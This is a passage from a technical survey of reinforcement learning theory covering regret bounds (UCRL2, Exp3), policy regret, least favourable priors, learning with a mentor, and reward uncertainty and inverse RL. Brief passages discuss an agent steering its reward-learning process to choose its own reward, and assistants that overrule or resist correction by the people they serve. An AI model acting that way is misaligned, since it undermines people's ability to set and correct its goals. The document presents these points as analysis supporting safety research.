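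*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the UCRL2 algorithm. It starts with no information about the MDP except its $S$ states, its $A$ actions and the fact that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It keeps a set of MDPs that fit its data and acts as if the most rewarding one were the real one. Theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, and the UCB rule from the first section applies it to single arms.

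UCRL2 repeats four steps:

1. For each action in each state, it computes the average reward $\hat r$ and the observed frequencies $\hat p$ of the next states.
2. It forms the set of all MDPs whose rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde p$ satisfy
$$|\tilde r-\hat r|\le\sqrt{\frac{7\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \|\tilde p-\hat p\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At/\delta)}{n}}$$
where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that action in that state (or 1 if it never has), $t$ is the current step, $\delta$ is the chance of failure the designer accepts, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences.
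3. It finds the MDP in this set that allows the highest long-run average reward, together with a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, and then returns to step 1.

The third step is a robust backup that assumes the best case instead of the worst. For each action, the algorithm shifts as much probability as the set allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. The set shrinks slowly. In the Chain problem with $\delta=0.05$, an agent that has tried an action 1,000 times in its first 10,000 steps can still shift almost half of the probability.

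If the true MDP is in the set, the highest achievable reward in the optimistic MDP is at least as high as in the true MDP. The agent's regret is therefore at most the difference between the reward the optimistic MDP predicted and the reward the agent earned. A large difference means that the optimistic MDP was wrong about states and actions the agent has just visited, and the new data narrow the set there. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same argument for tasks divided into episodes of fixed length.

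Jaksch and colleagues compare the agent with $\rho^*$, the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can earn. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$T\rho^*-\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

For each pair of states, take the policy that travels from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter $D$ is the largest of these averages. It enters the bound because the values of two states can differ by at most $D$. An agent in the worse state could reach the better one in at most $D$ steps on average, missing at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way.

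Jaksch and colleagues also show that every algorithm has expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP, if $S$ and $A$ are at least 10 and $T$ is large enough. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) later matched this rate up to logarithmic factors. The original upper bound is loose in small problems. In the Chain problem, the diameter is about 7.2, which is the average time to climb from the first state to the last. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is uninformative for the first 63 million steps because it exceeds $T$.

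The theorem assumes a finite diameter, which means that the agent can always get back, so it rules out traps. In the door example, the agent cannot return from either room, and the diameter is infinite. UCRL2 opens the door because one of the MDPs that fit its data has the better room behind it. In the bad world, it then loses 0.5 per step forever. Replacing the trap with a place that the agent can leave after a long time does not help much. At $T=DSA$ the lower bound on regret is $0.015\,T$, so for runs of that length no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below 0.015 per step.

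UCRL2 can also handle an MDP that changes occasionally. If the MDP changes $\ell-1$ times, restarting the algorithm on a fixed schedule gives a regret bound that grows as $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This bound is linear in $T$ when the MDP changes at every step.

### Rewards in any order

Suppose now that the agent pulls one of $K$ arms in each of $T$ rounds and sees only that arm's reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and need not come from any probability distribution. An opponent who knows the agent's algorithm may have picked them in advance.

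Such an opponent can prevent a deterministic agent from getting any reward. With two arms, the opponent can work out which arm the agent will pull in each round, then give that arm a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. After 10,000 rounds the agent has a total reward of 0, while pulling the better arm every round would have given at least 5,000.

Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002, solves the problem by randomizing. It is easiest to state in terms of losses, where the loss is 1 minus the reward. The agent keeps an estimated total loss $\hat L_a$ for each arm, starting at 0. In every round it does the following:

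1. It draws an arm, choosing arm $a$ with probability
$$p_a=\frac{e^{-\eta\hat L_a}}{\sum_b e^{-\eta\hat L_b}}$$
2. It observes the loss $\ell$ of the arm it drew and adds $\ell/p_a$ to that arm's estimate. The other estimates stay the same.

Dividing by $p_a$ makes up for the rounds in which the agent did not pull the arm. The estimate for an arm with loss $\ell_a$ rises by $\ell_a/p_a$ with probability $p_a$, which is $\ell_a$ on average. Each arm's estimate is therefore correct on average, although it is noisy.

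The number $\eta$ controls how fast the agent reacts. For any fixed arm, the agent's expected regret against always pulling that arm is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,T K}{2}$$

The first term is the cost of starting with equal probabilities, and the second comes from the noise in the estimates. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$ makes the terms equal and gives a bound of

$$\sqrt{2\,T K\ln K}$$

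For two arms and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.0083 and the bound is about 167, or 0.017 per round. A single result hardly changes the agent's choices. If the first arm it pulls gives no reward, the chance of pulling that arm again falls only from 50% to 49.6%.

Exp3 has something like a prior. If the agent starts with unequal probabilities $w_a$ and keeps the same update, the term $\ln K$ in the regret against arm $a$ becomes $\ln(1/w_a)$. The same expression, with $w(\mu)$ in place of $w_a$, limited the prediction error of a Bayesian agent that gave the truth a weight of $w(\mu)$. But Exp3's weights are not beliefs about how the rewards arise, and no arm has to be "true" for the bound to hold.

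Theorists call this kind of guarantee agnostic. The learner assumes nothing about the environment and competes with the best member of a fixed class of strategies, here the $K$ constant ones. Kosoy and Pathak point out that regret in such problems grows with the square root of the size of the class, so the guarantee is of little use when the class is large.

### A benchmark on the wrong sequence

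If the rewards are a fixed sequence, "the best arm in hindsight" has a clear meaning. It becomes misleading when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose that the agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with these rewards:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that always defects earns about 2,000, while one that always cooperates earns 6,000. Yet the defecting agent has no regret under the usual definition, which holds the opponent's moves fixed. The opponent defected in every round after the first, so always cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 0.6 in total.

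Exp3's bound still holds here, and it guarantees a bad result. Defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating in every round, so an agent with regret of at most 167 can cooperate in no more than about 830 rounds on average. Even if each of those rounds led to a reward of 1 in the next, the agent's total would be below 2,700, at least 3,300 less than it would have earned by cooperating throughout.

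Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) identified this flaw in the definition in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, noting that an algorithm can reach low regret by provoking the environment into punishing every action equally, in which case it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that the usual regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

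Let $g_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The usual regret and the alternative that Arora and colleagues propose, policy regret, are

$$\text{usual:}\quad\max_y\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)-g_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big]$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad\max_y\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t(y,\dots,y)-g_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big]$$

Policy regret compares the reward the agent earned with what it would have earned if it had chosen $y$ from the start and the environment had reacted to that choice.

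No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every environment. To prove this, Arora and colleagues pick an action $y$ that the agent chooses in the first round with some positive probability $p$. From the second round on, the reward is 0 if the agent's first action was $y$ and 1 otherwise. Always playing any other action would have earned the full reward, so the agent's policy regret is about $pT$. This is a trap, as in the door example. The usual regret is zero, because after the first round all actions give the same reward.

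A better guarantee is possible if each reward depends only on the current action and at most the $m$ actions before it. The agent can then divide the rounds into batches, repeat one action throughout each batch, and give Exp3 only the batch's average reward. Arora and colleagues prove that the policy regret of this method grows as $T^{2/3}$.

Tit-for-tat's move depends only on the previous round. When Exp3 repeats each action for ten rounds, cooperating earns an average of 0.54 to 0.6 per round and defecting earns 0.2 to 0.28, so Exp3 now learns to cooperate. Over 10,000 rounds, the theorem bounds its policy regret at about 2,000. This is much weaker than the bound of 167 on standard regret, but the benchmark is more useful because it accounts for how tit-for-tat would have responded to other actions.

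### When the transitions change too

An adversarial MDP has states as well as arms, and some part of it may change arbitrarily over time. Jaksch and colleagues describe a tractable case, which Even-Dar and colleagues studied, where the agent knows the fixed transition probabilities and the rewards change at every step independently of the agent's actions. The agent's regret against the best stationary policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, then grows only with $\sqrt T$. If an opponent chooses the rewards in response to the agent's history, the agent's loss may grow linearly.

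The problem is much harder when the transitions can change. Appel and Kosoy describe adversarial reinforcement learning as "plagued by statistical intractability results", meaning that the agent needs too much data, however fast its computer is. The secret sequence of 20 button presses from the previous section shows why seeing the states may not help. Suppose each press takes the agent into a left or right room, one of which is on the path to the prize. From a room on the path, a correct press leads to the next room on the path, while a wrong press takes the agent off the path for the rest of the episode.

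If the layout never changed and the agent knew that its presses had fixed results, it could test both buttons in each of 39 positions and find the prize within 78 episodes. If instead a fresh coin toss for each step decides before every episode which room is on the path, the rooms the agent sees are random whatever it does. The agent then learns only whether a complete sequence won the prize, so it needs about half a million episodes on average to find a winning sequence, while the best policy in hindsight still wins every episode.

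Running Exp3 with one arm per policy does not avoid the problem, because there are $2^{20}$ sequences and its regret bound falls below the number of episodes only after about 29 million episodes. UCRL2 needs far less data in a fixed MDP because what it learns about an action in a state applies to every policy that takes that action there. When transitions change, data from one policy may be useless for evaluating the others. Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic reinforcement learning is usually intractable in this statistical sense and that only very simple problems have good bounds.

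### The prior behind the worst case

Bayesian regret and worst-case regret are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Because an average cannot exceed the maximum, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve is at least as large as the lowest Bayesian regret under any prior, including the prior that makes this lowest Bayesian regret as large as possible. Statisticians call that prior least favourable. Under certain conditions, the two quantities are equal:

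$$\min_\pi\,\max_\nu\,\text{Reg}_T(\pi,\nu)\;=\;\max_w\,\min_\pi\,\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{Reg}_T(\pi,\nu)$$

This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, applied to a game in which the agent picks a policy, possibly at random, and nature picks a prior. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for finite sets of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a fixed number of steps. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extend it to infinite sets. They require the set of environments to be compact and the regret of each policy to be bounded and to vary continuously with the environment. (With infinite sets, suprema and infima replace the maxima and minima.)

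The door example satisfies these conditions. Both sides equal $0.25\,T$ there, and the least favourable prior is $q=0.5$.

The least favourable prior is less obvious in the two-pull problem, where the best policy for the worst case mixed two simpler ones and had a regret of 0.341. Under this prior, the unknown arm has probability 0.38 of always paying and 0.62 of never paying. Taking the known arm twice then has a Bayesian regret of $0.38\times0.9$, and trying the unknown arm first has one of $0.62\times0.55$. Both are 0.341, and no other policy does better.

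Hardly anyone would believe this prior about a slot machine. It is least favourable because, under it, every sensible policy risks a large loss. It depends on the problem as well as on the machine. If the known arm paid 0.7, the two probabilities would change even though the unknown arm would be the same.

Bongole and colleagues use the equality to turn Bayesian bounds into worst-case ones. Russo and Van Roy's bound for Thompson sampling, for instance, depends on the entropy of the best arm, which is at most $\ln K$ under every prior. So if each arm yields a reward with a fixed probability, some policy has a worst-case regret of at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 TK\ln K}$. For two arms and 10,000 rounds this is 83, which is half of Exp3's bound but applies to a narrower class of environments. The proof shows that such a policy exists but doesn't construct it.

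### Computing least favourable priors

*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) proposed using worst-case priors in MDPs when a designer does not know which prior to choose. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed algorithms for finding these priors. For a finite set of MDPs, their algorithm repeatedly computes the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior near the centre of the remaining candidate priors. It then uses that policy's regret in each MDP to rule out, with high probability, at least a third of those candidates. For an infinite set, they alternate between adjusting the policy to reduce regret and adjusting the prior to increase it, but in general this may fail to find the true solution.

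The objective is minimax regret because a worst-case prior for reward could make every reward zero, and all policies would then perform equally well. For two arms with independent Beta priors and a discount factor of 0.9, the least favourable prior found was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which puts slightly more weight on extreme values than the uniform prior does. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the least favourable prior moved away from the extremes.

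A policy can be Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior and still have high worst-case regret. In the door example at $q=0.5$, entering and staying have the same expected reward, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, including one that enters at once and loses $0.5\,T$ in the bad world. The policy with the best guarantee is the one with equal regret in both worlds. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise found that, for two random MDPs, the minimax policy was a mixture of two best responses to the least favourable prior. In tests with 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. They also trained approximate policies for MDPs with five states and compared them under six priors. The minimax policy was the most robust overall.

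Such a policy is "prior-free" in that nobody has to state a belief and the guarantee holds in every environment of the class. But it is also Bayes-optimal for a particular prior, which the designer chooses indirectly by choosing the class, the number of steps and the benchmark. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which applies the method to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, guarantees the best worst-case result only for the partners in its training set.

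UCRL2 and Exp3 do not reach the exact minimum, so they need not be Bayes-optimal for any prior. Their guarantees still depend on the choice of class. UCRL2's class excludes traps, and Exp3's benchmark leaves out the effect of the agent's actions on later rewards. If the designer puts both worlds of the door example back into the class, the limit of $0.25\,T$ applies again.

### Learning from a mentor

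An agent can escape this limit if somebody else knows which doors are dangerous. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor, which then acts in the agent's place. The advisor need not be very skilled. Kosoy assumes that it never takes an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run and that it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

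The agent starts with a uniform prior over $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both an MDP and how the advisor behaves in it. As in Thompson sampling, it samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for a while. If the advisor might take the action this policy recommends under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

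In the door example, the advisor never opens the door in the bad world. Suppose that in the good world it opens the door 10% of the time. An agent that delegates until the advisor opens the door, and gives up after 44 attempts, has a less than 1% chance of giving up in the good world. Over 1,000 steps, its expected regret is about 9 in the good world and zero in the bad world. Without the advisor, the best guarantee was an expected regret of 250.

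Kosoy's general bound on average regret is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. To halve the average regret, the agent has to plan 16 times further ahead, and it then delegates about twice as many times. The bound also grows as $N^{3/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so it is most useful when $N is small. Kosoy first proves a Bayesian bound and then derives a guarantee for every hypothesis, which is weaker by another factor of $N$.

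In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the prior over environments. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. A low average risk is not enough, because a 0.1% risk per round leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

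To use the mentor's answers elsewhere, the agent needs some connection between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the payoff of action $y$ in situation $x$ and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for some constant $L$. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is thus almost as safe as asking again.

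Even this is not enough. They prove that in general an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided. The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if, for example, a learner predicting the mentor's choices can be forced into only a limited number of mistakes. Both the total added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking then approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

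Later work by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to ordinary rewards in MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks for help in unfamiliar states. Both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than $T$. With $n$-dimensional states, the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. At that rate, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten, because the agent meets far more unfamiliar states.

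Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of the environment, but it does know which situations are similar and what kind of policy the mentor has, and it learns the rest by asking the mentor. In the door example, the mentor's behaviour replaces the number $q$ as the agent's reason to enter or stay. The mentor therefore needs the knowledge that a good prior would contain, though nobody has to write it down as probabilities.

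An overcautious mentor affects the two approaches differently. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's own performance, so if the mentor never opens the door, an agent that copies it has zero regret, even in the good world, where it misses 0.5 per step. Kosoy's agent is supposed to reach the optimum, but an overcautious mentor violates the assumption that mentors sometimes take the best action. The agent would conclude from the mentor's refusals that the door leads to the trap.

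## Choosing under several possible reward functions

Most agents described so far either knew what each outcome was worth or saw a reward after each action. An agent can also be uncertain about the reward function, and the effect of a prior then depends on whether the agent will ever see its rewards.

When an agent observes its rewards, such as payments from a slot machine, data can correct a prior over rewards just as they can correct a prior over transitions. Often, though, the agent doesn't observe a reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction". Unless success has a simple, objective measure, the reward function describes what some person wants. A robot clearing a table can observe where the glasses end up, but not how much their owner minds a broken one.

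Suppose act A is worth 10 under reward function 1 and 0 under reward function 2, while act B is worth 1 under both. The agent gives reward function 1 a probability of $p$. If it chooses only once, it should take A when $10p>1$, or $p>0.1$. If it chooses 100 times and sees its reward after each choice, one try of A reveals the true reward function, so A is worth trying whenever $p>1/901$. If it never sees its rewards, the threshold stays at 0.1 however often it chooses.

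### Why only the mean reward matters

An agent that will learn nothing more about its reward function acts as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. To prove this, let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected return under reward function $R$ is then

$$V^\pi_R=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

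which is linear in $R$. Averaging over a prior $w$ gives

$$\sum_R w(R)\,V^\pi_R=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\sum_R w(R)\,R(s,a)=V^\pi_{\bar R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean reward function. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the optimal policy for $\bar R$.

The middle step works only because $\mu^\pi$ is the same for every $R$. This is true if the agent's observations do not depend on the reward function, because its actions then cannot depend on it either. An agent that saw its rewards could behave differently under different reward functions, and the step would fail. The result also holds when the transitions are unknown, as long as the prior treats them as independent of the rewards.

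Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for finite-state MDPs in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts it beyond that case.

Two priors with the same mean thus lead to the same behaviour, even if one is nearly certain and the other extremely vague. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example on a grid where the agent knows every tile's reward almost exactly, except for one. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After updating on demonstrations, an agent that plans with the mean reward walks across the unknown tile, because it values that route at 8.0 and the way around at 5.2. If the agent maximizes the mean minus two standard deviations instead of the expected reward, it values crossing at 2.7 and goes around.

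Apart from its mean reward function, the prior matters only if the agent can still learn. At $p=0.5$, the mean reward function makes A worth 5 and B worth 1. An agent certain of those values would also take A, but it would gain nothing from more information. The uncertain agent would give up as much as 0.5 in reward to learn the true reward function before choosing, because half the time it would switch to B and gain 1.

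This calculation assumes that the agent can discover the reward function but not influence it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent learns it by learning facts about the environment. Evidence may then change the agent's mean reward function, but under any policy, the expected value of that mean after future evidence equals its present value.

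They contrast this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A banker's reward function would give the child a reward of 10, and a doctor's would give 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother, which means it has chosen its reward function rather than learned it. If the child regarded the advice as evidence about a fixed fact, asking would teach it nothing, because it already knows both answers.

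### Three rules for one choice

The choice between A and B also shows how decision rules differ when the reward stays hidden. An agent using maximin takes B, because B guarantees 1 and any chance of taking A lowers that guarantee. An agent using minimax regret randomizes. If it takes A with probability $x$, its expected regret is $9(1-x)$ under reward function 1 and $x$ under reward function 2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, so the agent takes A with probability $x=0.9$.

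The table shows what happens to each rule when the designer rewrites reward function 2 without changing that function's ranking of policies.

| | Original rewards | Reward function 2 multiplied by 100 | 10 added to reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A and B under reward function 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Value of A and B under reward function 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 100 | 10 and 11 |
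| A Bayesian takes A if $p$ exceeds | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Maximin takes A with probability | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Minimax regret takes A with probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

### The units of a reward function

If reward function 2 were the only possibility, multiplying it by 100 would not change which policy is best, because every policy's return would be multiplied by the same factor. With two possible reward functions, the same change raises the Bayesian threshold from 0.1 to 100/109, so an agent with $p=0.5$ switches from A to B. A prior over reward functions therefore has to specify their relative scale as well as how likely each one is.

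The agent's choices depend only on the product of each reward function's probability and scale. Setting $p=0.5$ and multiplying reward function 2 by 100 produces the same behaviour as keeping the original units and setting $p=1/101$. The same difficulty arose with Savage's theorem, where an observer could not separate what an agent believed from how much it cared about each environment.

Observing people does not reveal the units of their reward functions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of various kinds could reveal about a reward function. Even a learner that knew somebody's preferences between all lotteries over courses of events could not detect multiplication by a positive constant, changes that add the same amount to every possible total, or changes to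 rewards for events that can never happen. They find that such ambiguity is usually harmless when the goal is an optimal policy for a single reward function in a fixed environment. But it matters when the agent averages two reward functions whose relative scale is unknown.

People's mistakes may seem to supply the missing scale. A common model assumes that a person picks B over A with probability

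$$\frac{e^{\beta G_B}}{e^{\beta G_A}+e^{\beta G_B}}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the returns and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. Someone who picks B 73% of the time then values it 1 unit more than A if $\beta=1$, but 100 units more if $\beta=0.01$. The scale comes from the assumed value of $\beta$. Skalse and colleagues also caution that this extra information depends on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

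Some reward functions may have no common unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that divides its confidence among several moral theories and treats each as a reward function. If one theory's rewards are measured in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second has far too much influence over the weighted sum. According to the paper, there is probably no conversion rate between theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties.

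One possible convention is to rescale every reward function so that the best and worst available acts differ by 1. In the example, this raises the threshold for A to 0.5. But the result depends on which other acts are available. Suppose the agent could also take an act worth 1 under reward function 1 and −90 under reward function 2. B is at least as good under both, so the agent has no reason to take the new act. Adding it still widens the gap between the best and worst acts under reward function 2 from 1 to 91 before rescaling, which lowers the threshold for A from 0.5 to 1/92.

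### Maximin over a set of rewards

A designer who cannot justify a prior can look for the policy with the highest guaranteed return over a set of reward functions. Grand-Clément shows that this is much easier than planning against uncertain transitions, because return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. For a finite list $R_1,\dots,R_K$, a computer has to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)\ \text{ for every } i$$

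where $\mu$ ranges over the discounted visit counts that some policy can produce. This is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve efficiently, and the set of rewards does not have to be rectangular. The resulting policy may need to randomize, but it does not need to remember the past.

A policy that ignores the past is good enough here because the agent never sees its rewards. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent does not know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin at every step guarantees an expected return of 5. An agent that sees its first reward can guarantee 9.5 by choosing the better action from then on. As with uncertain transitions, this advantage disappears if the set of possible reward functions also includes every mixture of the two.

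If the set is not rectangular, the best policy can depend on the starting state, so a maximin agent may abandon its plan once it learns where it has started, as in the urn example. More basically, maximin compares reward functions by their absolute levels. Adding 10 to reward function 2 doesn't change which act is better or by how much, but it switches maximin from always taking B to always taking A. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that the zero of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so worst-case planning needs a reference point. If the designer sets B's value to zero under both reward functions, A is worth 9 or −1, and maximin picks B. If the designer sets A's value to zero instead, B is worth −9 or 1, and maximin picks A. Maximin picks the reference act unless some alternative is better under every reward function.

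*Inverse Reward Design* suggests the agent's initial state as one possible reference point, so an agent very unsure of its rewards tends to stay where it is. This can be a sensible default, but it builds in a preference for inaction. The paper also acknowledges that a risk-averse robot avoids a possible pot of gold as well as possible lava.

Multiplying reward function 2 by 100 moves the Bayesian and minimax-regret agents towards B, the better act under that reward function, but moves the maximin agent towards A. B now earns so much under reward function 2 that its worst case becomes reward function 1, under which A earns more.

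### Minimax regret over a set of rewards

Regret does not depend on the zero point of the reward scale, because adding a constant to every reward raises the benchmark and the agent's return equally. Regan and Boutilier also prefer regret to maximin because it penalizes a policy only where another policy would have done better, as in the example of the two machines.

The policy that minimizes worst-case regret can be hard to compute. For a short list of reward functions, a computer can find the optimal return for each one and then solve a linear program much like the one for maximin. But a designer is more likely to specify a range for each reward. Song and Marrero credit Xu and Mannor with a 2009 proof that minimizing worst-case regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard. For a fixed policy, the largest regret occurs at a corner of the set of possible reward functions, where every reward is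 at one end of its range. With 20 uncertain rewards, there are about a million corners.

Regan and Boutilier avoid listing all the corners. Their method finds the best policy against a few reward functions, then searches for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. It adds that function to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. They report that this usually takes few rounds, but each search is a hard problem, with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) instead builds on a method that computes every policy that is optimal for some possible reward function.

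Minimax regret still requires the reward functions to share common units. In the example, multiplying reward function 2 by 100 cuts the probability of taking A from 0.90 to 0.08. Adding an act that the rule does not choose can also reverse its choice between the other two. Suppose the agent cannot randomize. With the original rewards it takes A, whose largest regret is 1, against 9 for B. Now add an act C, worth 0 under reward function 1 and 10 under reward function 2. The largest regrets become 10 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, so the agent switches from A to B.

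### Keeping every undominated policy

An agent can avoid choosing units, zeros and probabilities by keeping every policy that no other policy dominates across the possible reward functions. Neither A nor B dominates the other in any column of the table. For a finite list of reward functions with shared transitions, Grand-Clément proves that the undominated policies are exactly those optimal for some weighted average of the rewards with all weights positive. Keeping all of these policies therefore leaves the prior and the units open.

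The drawback is that the agent's preferences are incomplete. It has no preference between A and B, but it isn't indifferent either. An indifferent agent would prefer A if A's value rose by 0.1 under both reward functions. Here the improved A is still worse than B under reward function 2, so the two remain incomparable. The set of undominated policies can also be too large to help the agent choose. If an MDP has 20 states with two actions each, and either action could be the better one in each state independently, none of the roughly one million deterministic policies is dominated.

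Permissible choices can also add up to a bad result. Suppose the agent has A and may exchange it for B. It may then exchange B for an act worth 9 under reward function 1 and −1 under reward function 2. Neither exchange is clearly a mistake, but making both leaves the agent with an act worth 1 less than A under each reward function. The agent can prevent this by comparing whole sequences of choices, or by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse.

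Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that AI assistants need to represent incomplete preferences because people have them. Developers often train reward models on comparisons where a person must pick one of two answers. If the person finds the answers incomparable, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that assumes complete preferences will interpret such reversals as limited rationality. An assistant that is too sure of what a person wants, and considers the person irrational, has less reason to let them overrule it.

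An assistant that recognizes incomparability can let the person choose. If it has to act alone, it needs another rule to choose among the undominated policies. A fixed default or a random draw would work, but neither accounts for how much is at stake under each reward function, because comparing the stakes requires common units, which the assistant does not assume.

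## Learning a reward function from people

An agent that never observes its rewards can still learn about them from people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In the Bayesian version, the agent starts with a prior over reward functions and a model of how people choose, and updates the prior as it observes what people do. If that model is wrong, or if several reward functions lead to the same behaviour, more data may not correct a wrong prior.

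### From choices to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir apply the model of noisy choice from the previous section to every state. A person with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a|s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the person can expect after taking $a$ and acting optimally from then on, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably the person chooses.

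In the previous section's example, act A was worth 10 under reward function 1 and 0 under reward function 2, while act B was worth 1 under both. Suppose the agent gives both functions equal weight and sees a person choose B once. If $\beta=1$, the probability of reward function 1 falls to about 0.02%. If $\beta=0.1$, it falls only to 36%. Averaged over the two functions, A is then worth 3.6 and B is worth 1, so the agent takes A even though the person took B. It switches to B only after the person chooses B four times in a row.

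Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Choi and Kim's objection that planning with the posterior mean can contradict the expert's behaviour in this way. With $\beta=0.1$ the contradiction is reasonable, because a person with reward function 1 would choose B by mistake 29% of the time. But the designer supplied $\beta$, and its value determines whether the agent overrules the person.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

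If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward function of zero can explain anything an optimal person does. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an early algorithm by Ng and Russell penalizes large rewards, which favours functions that are zero in most states. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the person acts optimally and the agent knows the whole policy, this algorithm picks the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, so the penalty has the same effect as that prior.

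Even unlimited data leave many candidates. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof for people who choose with the exponential probabilities above, except that their future choices are noisy too. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward function to

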